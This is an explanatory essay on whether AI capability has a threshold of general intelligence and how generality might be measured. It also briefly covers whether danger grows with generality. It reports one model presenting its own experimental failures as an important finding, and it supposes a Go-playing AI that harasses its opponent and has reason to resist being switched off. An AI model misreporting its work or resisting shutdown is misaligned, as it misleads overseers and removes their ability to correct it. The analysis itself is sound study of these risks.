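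Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. Psychologists' methods ignore size because people don't have a parameter count. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, and those capabilities and measurement error affect benchmark scores. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. The new model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that extrapolate from size without allowing for measurement error.

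The general factor may still be real, since larger models may be better at most things, just as larger brains may be. But its link to size suggests that it reflects a quantity developers can increase by degrees. Size is only part of the explanation. Among 42 models whose size Beaty and colleagues knew, creativity correlated at 0.69 with the total number of parameters but at only 0.37 with the number a model uses for each word, which can be much smaller.

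Training data could have a similar effect. Most models learn from much the same internet text, and a developer that filters out low-quality documents may make a model better at both history and programming. The shared documents are like the shared dice in Thomson's example.

Release date also matters, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every correlation remained positive. So the general factor isn't just a product of steady progress. But this correction can't remove differences in size or data between models released at the same time.

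### Whether the general factor is shrinking

Krakauer's main claim is that the factor grew and then weakened. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and divided them into four periods. He used two sets of benchmarks. The smaller set covered exam questions from many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks, and the larger set added graduate-level science questions.

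| Period | First component's share, four benchmarks | Models | First component's share, five benchmarks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% | 3 | – | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% | 8 | 92% | 7 |
| April to September 2024 | 80% | 7 | 77% | 7 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% | 4 | – | – |

The last period began when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It includes only four models, and four unrelated benchmarks given to four models would typically produce a first component with around 60% of the variance. The fall to 64% is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models have a different mix of abilities. Krakauer accepts that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and treats the result as only descriptive.

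The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is more reliable, because both figures pass parallel analysis. Krakauer thinks developers had stopped taking the same approach. In 2023 they mostly trained larger models on more data, and later some specialised in programming or tool use.

A more mundane explanation is that models had less room to differ as their average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. If general ability accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in each of five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the total variance. If the standard deviation of general ability across models then halves and nothing else changes, that share falls to 75%. A study of closely related monkeys can also find a smaller first component if the monkeys differ little in general ability.

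After Krakauer also removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models trade some abilities off against others. But removing a first component itself tends to make the remaining correlations negative. With *k* equally correlated tests, they always equal −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, so the removal alone would produce almost exactly the average he found. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there may be narrower abilities under the general one.

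### Emergent abilities and harsh scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, described what looked like many small thresholds. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80%.

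Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

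Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* will complete the task correctly with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

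As accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had gained a new ability, though they could have predicted the change by tracking accuracy per step.

This is a strong argument against a threshold in the mechanism, but a weaker one against a threshold in effects. If a cyberattack needs 50 steps and any slip exposes it, the attacker has to get every step right, and the chance of that jumps from 0.5% to 61% as accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99. One modest new skill could produce that jump. If a model with an accuracy of 0.90 learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy becomes 0.99.

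### Jumps that scoring does not explain

Some jumps do seem to come from the learning itself. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that they had trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 97-hour clock, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. One network learned its training examples within about a thousand steps, but for a long time it did no better than chance on examples it had not seen. After hundreds of thousands more steps, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

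Neel Nanda and colleagues took a similar network apart in 2023. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and then add the angles, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network's mechanism for doing sums developed gradually while its score on new examples stayed low. The score jumped near the end, when training had removed the memorised answers that were interfering. In this case, a gradual change in the mechanism produced a sudden change in ability. This gives some hope that looking inside a model could provide early warning of new abilities, but Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had already worked out how the finished network did the sums.

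Larger models can show something similar. In *DELTA-Code* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained language models by trial and error on types of programming problem that the models had failed at every attempt. The models got almost no reward for a long time, then rose abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. What they had learned helped with related problems and new combinations of the same skills, but much less with problems that needed a very different approach. These jumps were real but fairly narrow, whereas a threshold in general intelligence ought to improve many unrelated abilities at once.

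Luck is another source of jumps. Developers start each training run from random numbers, so two runs with the same design and data can end up with different abilities. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models on tasks such as adding longer numbers than the models had seen in training. The copies tended to either master a task or fail at it, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with model size.

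An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a successful run scores 95% and an unsuccessful one scores 5%:

| Relative size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises by the same amount each time, but someone who trained only one model of each size would see a leap between sizes 4 and 8. Developers can afford very few runs of their largest models, so their results usually look more like the last column. Each finished model either has the ability or lacks it, which fits the threshold claim, but there is no critical size at which models gain it, which fits the continuum claim. This matters for safety because a smaller model's failure at a task is only weak evidence that a slightly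 larger one will fail too.

### Steady acceleration and sudden steps

Looking at progress over time may help, since a threshold in general ability should show up across many tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. The task lengths below come from Understanding AI, a newsletter, and the last column follows from them:

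| Model | Released | Task length | Time per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Gains this large don't require a new mechanism. In the earlier example, a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If its error rate halves, it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. If error rates kept halving at regular intervals, the length of the tasks models can finish would grow exponentially, and the growth would speed up if developers got better at reducing errors.

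The arrival of reasoning models looks more like a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't show exactly what shape the change took.

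Progress at Anthropic, a leading developer, may have sped up again by late 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The best estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

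The estimate is quite sensitive to method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

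AI progress can look like a sudden jump or a steady trend, depending on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that data from internal models ruled this out and pointed to a faster trend. So when a developer keeps models secret, steady acceleration can look like a threshold to outsiders.

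How sudden progress looks also depends on the choice of scale. *General capability* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of a known and constant size. Task lengths shoot upward when plotted in hours, but are much closer to a straight line when each step up the axis is a doubling. Going "twice as fast" on an index means gaining twice as many points a year, and nobody knows whether a point near the top represents as much ability as a point near the bottom. Stretching the scale can make almost any curve look steeper, though it can't put a break in a continuous one. There will always be gaps between one model and the next, because developers release separate models rather than a continuous stream of them.

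### Whether a faster trend is evidence for a threshold

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, feedback from AI into AI research would explain it without a threshold in general intelligence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment. Models improve because developers use more computing power and find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed.

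Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

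This calculation doesn't require a model to change in kind. Slightly better models speed up research slightly, which produces better models sooner. Whether progress then explodes or levels off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, as in the geometric series. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time. If that extrapolation holds, AI's effects could have a very sharp threshold even if the models themselves don't.

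Anthropic's "threshold" for this kind of acceleration is a line in its safety policy, not a claim about minds. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning line. Anthropic could have set these lines elsewhere, such as at one and a half or three times the old rate.

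A faster trend does little to distinguish a threshold from a continuum. It fits the threshold claim, because Ruthenis expected rapid improvement soon after a model became general, but a continuum with feedback also predicts acceleration. Knowing which abilities improved would be more informative. Most of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerned tasks with clear answers, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers.

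Progress looks slower outside mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests that METR added in November to measure judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A general mechanism that had just switched on should have helped with these tasks too. The pattern fits better with training that improves whatever developers can check. A sudden improvement in judgment, without training aimed at it, would be much better evidence for a threshold than a further speed-up in mathematics and programming.

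## How to measure the generality of one AI system

A general factor describes a group of models, so it doesn't measure how general a particular model is. Averaging one model's scores on many tests can miss differences in generality. For example, a system that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four tests has the same average as one that scores 0.75 on each, although the first fails one test completely.

The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, distinguishes the two systems. The first gets 0 and the second gets 0.75. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If the first system's worst score rose from 0 to 0.01, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.32.

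Anyone who proposes a measure of generality has to decide which tasks count, how much each counts, and how far strength at one can make up for weakness at another.

### Counting every possible environment

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. They defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

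The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that gets full reward in the first and none in the others scores 0.25, while an agent that gets none in the first and full reward in the others scores about 0.16. The narrower agent scores higher because the measure is still a kind of average and doesn't separate generality from ability.

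The main objection is that the weights depend on the programming language. If the shortest programs in another language were 5, 3 and 2 bits long, the same agents would score 0.03 and 0.38, and their ranking would reverse. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long programs, but most of the weight goes to short ones. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. The definition works better as an ideal than as a test. AIXI, the planner that needs infinite computing power, gets the highest possible score by design.

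### Counting how much a system needs to learn

Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns his own definition, the efficiency of learning new skills, into a formula. Leaving out some weights, it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

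Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system was prepared for. Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them equal. The game's generalisation difficulty is 20 units for both, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 40 units of practice and the other needs 190. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of knowledge and practice gives the first a score of 20/50, or 0.4, and the second a score of 20/200, or 0.1.

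The denominator of this formula is hard to estimate for a language model, because the model has read a large part of the internet and nobody knows how much of that helps with a new puzzle. To reduce this problem, Chollet designed the ARC series of puzzles, which need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. If everyone who takes the test has that knowledge, differences in preparation should matter less.

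### Counting success at each level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate generality from capability by plotting a system's success rate, ψ, against the difficulty of the task, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then measure how far the curve is from a clean drop, where the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it:

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

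Generality is 1 divided by the spread. The table shows the results of these formulas for three imaginary systems, with tasks distributed evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Everything above 5 and nothing below | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

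All three systems would average 50% on an ordinary test. The first is the most general because it never fails a task that is easier than one it can do, which also makes it the most predictable. Unlike *g*, these figures don't depend on who else took the test. A system can also be general but weak. One that could do every trivial task and nothing else would have infinite generality and almost no capability.

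Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried this on puzzles that ask for the missing letter in a series. One simple program that looked for arithmetic progressions had higher capability than most people but was less general. It solved some hard series that followed such progressions and failed easy ones that didn't. In another experiment, simple learning programs were more general than people with similar capability. That result covers only one narrow family of tasks, so it doesn't show that the programs had broader abilities than people overall.

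The answer also depends on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. The most general program was a kind of decision tree by one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine, which works differently, by another. The problem is worse in comparisons between AI and people. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a person and trivial for a computer. A pocket calculator is therefore oddly specialized on a scale of human difficulty, since it does hard tasks and fails at easy ones, but on a scale of computer operations it looks much more like a weak system that handles only easy tasks.

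Dhar and colleagues want researchers to stop asking whether a model is intelligent and ask how generally it performs. They first define generality as average performance across tasks, then argue that an average isn't enough, because two models with the same average may fail at completely different levels of difficulty. They adopt the idea of spread, but with a different formula:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

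Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. This version is clearly worse than the 2021 formula because it gives strange results. In the table above, the first and third systems would both have a spread of 3.2, although one solves only easy tasks and the other only hard ones. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 10 would have a spread of 9.1, so it would count as less general than one that stopped at 5.

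Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others tried to measure difficulty more rigorously in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They use a language model to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of a subject, following rubrics that people wrote. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in reasoning but 2 in science will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in both. The result is a profile instead of one number, and researchers can use it to make testable predictions. But the scales will miss any demand that nobody thought to include in the rubrics.

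### Comparing models with people

Other proposals use people as the yardstick. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which sorts AI systems into a grid. One side of the grid has levels of performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
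| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The other side of the grid has two columns, "narrow" and "general". Morris and colleagues called AlphaGo a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT an emerging AGI. The grid is easy to understand, but it has five grades of skill and only two of breadth, so it can't show that one general system is more general than another. A system reaches a level in the "general" column if it meets that level's standard on most of a wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later.

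Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on what "most" means in the definition. The business school professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualified, and called it "Jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

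*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from the correlations between human test scores.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
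| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table shows GPT-5's uneven profile very clearly, but the total hides it. Fares Fourati replied with *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which penalises weak domains. It uses a family of averages:

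M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This gives the even profile at the start of this section the same 0.75, but the profile with a zero gets only about 0.24. GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24%.

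The geometric mean is closer to what most people mean by generality, but it can penalize a single weakness too heavily. A blind person would lose much of their score because of one domain, though few people would say that blindness makes a mind much less general. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 0 because it can't store long-term memories. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as one domain, with a score of 2 out of 10, the geometric mean would have been 0.54, while the ordinary mean would have risen only from 0.57 to 0.61.

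A deeper objection is that a test may not measure the same ability in a model as it does in a person. Reddy (2025) argues in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that using human test batteries on language models is a category error. The paper's results don't settle the matter, because they include both near-zero and perfect accuracy on the same kind of knowledge question. In one example, an exact-match rule gives a model no credit for answering a question about the capital of France with a full sentence instead of just "Paris", but better marking would fix that problem.

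Haznitrama and colleagues have stronger evidence. In their test with tokens hidden in boxes, people found it hard to remember which boxes they had already opened. Models didn't need to remember, because they had a full record of their moves, but several still did very badly when the boxes appeared in a picture. People scored about 0.81 on picture puzzles and 0.44 on a symbolic version, while models tended to do better with symbols. A low "working memory" score may therefore reflect a memory problem in a person but difficulty using visual information in a model.

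The ten domains may also omit some abilities, since tests of how people differ give little weight to abilities that nearly all people share, such as remembering on Thursday what they were doing on Monday. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed its own list of ten abilities, including learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own limits. It also proposed comparing a model with the whole range of human scores. The new list covers some of the gaps, but people still have to choose what goes on it.

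### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's approach had its hardest test in 2026, when *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues) introduced a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first, and people can solve all of them. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with a typical person, so it rewards learning from little experience.

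| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March figure comes from R&D World and the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

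The two setups differ in what a model can carry from one move to the next. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

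A model's measured generality therefore depends partly on the software around it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But a person who forgot every thought between moves would do badly too. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35% with no reasoning, 18% with a little and 63% with the most. In the adapted setup, it scored between 97% and 100% at every reasoning level. That suggests the standard setup measures both how well a model learns and how well it takes notes.

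In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI. This is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which is generality in the learning sense.

The result is weaker evidence about learning in general. ARC Prize doesn't consider it proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The test games were not public, but their format was, and outsiders can't tell how much developers had trained their models on similar games since March. This is the same problem of prior knowledge that arises in Chollet's formula. A player can also pick up the rules of a game quickly without improving much over many attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled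 to get better at a complex board game by playing it, though those models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

The rise from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months looks very much like a threshold, though some of it is due to harsh scoring. When the benchmark launched, its formula squared the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that needed ten times as many actions as a person got 1% rather than 10%. Even so, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change. It also reports that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. So each game may have its own small threshold, and GPT-6 Astra may have passed many of them because it was somewhat better at working out rules. With only one score per model, we can't distinguish that from a single large threshold.

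### What happened on real work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI has also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well models do its own staff's work.

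Even for general models, the index hides differences across domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Claude led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), Epoch's staff gave models real work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of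 the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The index must leave out something that matters for this work. That could be the ability to tell what the user wants, which Mowshowitz says is extremely hard for GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model can solve extremely hard problems. A mathematics benchmark would never reveal this weakness, because its questions always make clear what the user wants.

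However, Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, and the models rank differently on another set of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. This selection suits tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a measure of generality should include tasks where AI is not expected to do well.

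### What a good measure would include

Any measure of generality depends on a choice of tasks, so a good one would state the range of tasks it covers and draw new tasks from that range after the model has finished training. It would include the easy tasks that test designers often drop, because a system with uneven abilities may fail them. It would also include tasks that take weeks to learn, since learning quickly within a single game is only part of what people mean by the ability to learn.

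Evaluators should report the results as a profile that clearly shows the system's weakest areas before combining them into one number. They should also report what memory, tools and budget the model had, and how much its scores varied between attempts, because a system that succeeds at a task only some of the time is less general than its best score suggests. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the easier picture version of the box test three times, its average score was 0.41 and the standard deviation was 0.38.

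The most useful way to check a measure is to see whether it predicts performance on tasks that nobody used to build it. Kearns similarly argues that people care about mathematics benchmarks only because they want to know whether a model can do mathematics. In November, Epoch's index did a poor job of predicting how models performed on Epoch's own work, though this was a very small test, with two models and one employer. Profiles such as Zhou's seem more promising, because they predict which tasks a model will fail as well as how many.

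A measure for finding thresholds should rise smoothly when ability rises smoothly. Otherwise, the measure itself may create a jump, as a geometric mean does when one score moves from 0 to 0.01.

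## Whether danger grows with generality

An AI system can be dangerous in two ways. People can misuse it, for example to make a weapon or break into a bank's computers. Or the system can pursue its own goals and resist attempts to stop or correct it, which researchers call loss of control. Generality matters to both dangers, but much more to the second. A person who misuses a narrow system supplies whatever it lacks, such as a plan, a laboratory and a motive. A system that escapes human control has to supply most of these itself.

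### More routes to a goal

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Go. AlphaGo's goal is to win, but it can plan only in terms of legal moves. A more general AI with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can make phone calls. It could then call its opponent in the middle of the night. Nobody would have to program this trick into it. The result of a real game depends on much more than the moves, including the opponent's sleep, the journey to the match and the computers that run the AI, and a planner that understands any of these could use it to win.

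A plan that passes through several domains works only if the planner understands all of them. Knowing about phones is no help to an AI that knows nothing about sleep. So the number of possible plans can grow much faster than the AI's knowledge:

| Domains the AI understands | Pairs of domains it could combine | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 |

Most of these combinations would be useless for winning at Go, so the table doesn't measure danger. But anyone who wants to stop the AI from cheating has to anticipate the combinations that work. Some of them would involve the AI's own operators, because the AI can't win if someone switches it off halfway through the game. An AI that understands this has a reason to prevent being switched off, even though its only goal is to win at Go.

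Here too, a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose the AI estimates that it has a 70% chance of winning if it plays normally, and a 60% chance if it also makes the call, because a clumsy call might get it disqualified. As it learns more about people, the second figure slowly rises. When it passes 70%, the AI starts making calls, even though it hasn't just acquired the all-purpose planning procedure that Ruthenis describes. Until then, someone watching only its behaviour would have seen an honest player.

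The example assumes that the AI's only goal is to win. Human Go players also know about phones and sleep, and very few of them do this. A more general AI would also be better at recognizing that its developers would object. So generality gives a system more harmful options, but whether it takes them depends on the goals it learned in training and on how much it can do without permission. An AI that only suggests moves to a person can't phone anyone, though it could try to persuade the person to.

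### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high generality with high autonomy and high intelligence. By autonomy he means acting without much human oversight, and by intelligence he means expert-level skill at the tasks a system does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent in this sense but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-4 was general, but he doesn't rate it highly on autonomy or intelligence.

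He proposes that the rules should get stricter with each property a system has:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved case that the risk of major harm is low, with independent audits |
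| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |

Aguirre's proposal would also limit computing power to 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The training limit is about 50 times what GPT-4 used. Governments would prohibit anything above either limit until an international agreement raised it. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if nobody could show they were at fault. They could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies would then build "Tool AI", which he thinks could provide most of the benefits people want from AI.

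The scheme fits loss of control better than misuse. Aguirre cites MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays other games, as an example of a system that is both general and intelligent. It would therefore fall in the third row of the table, while AlphaFold would be in the second. A virology model as skilled and narrow as AlphaFold would face lighter rules than a program that plays games. Aguirre partly anticipates this problem in a footnote, where he says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That seems right, but it makes an exception for a danger that his three properties don't capture.

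The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He counts a system as autonomous if it could easily be made so, which means developers can't avoid the label by leaving out autonomy that is easy to add. But the leading models of late 2026 already work as agents on long tasks, so under his definitions they probably belong in the last row or close to it. If so, developers are already at the edge of the danger zone, and his proposal would no longer be mainly a way to keep them from reaching it.

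### Narrow systems that people could misuse

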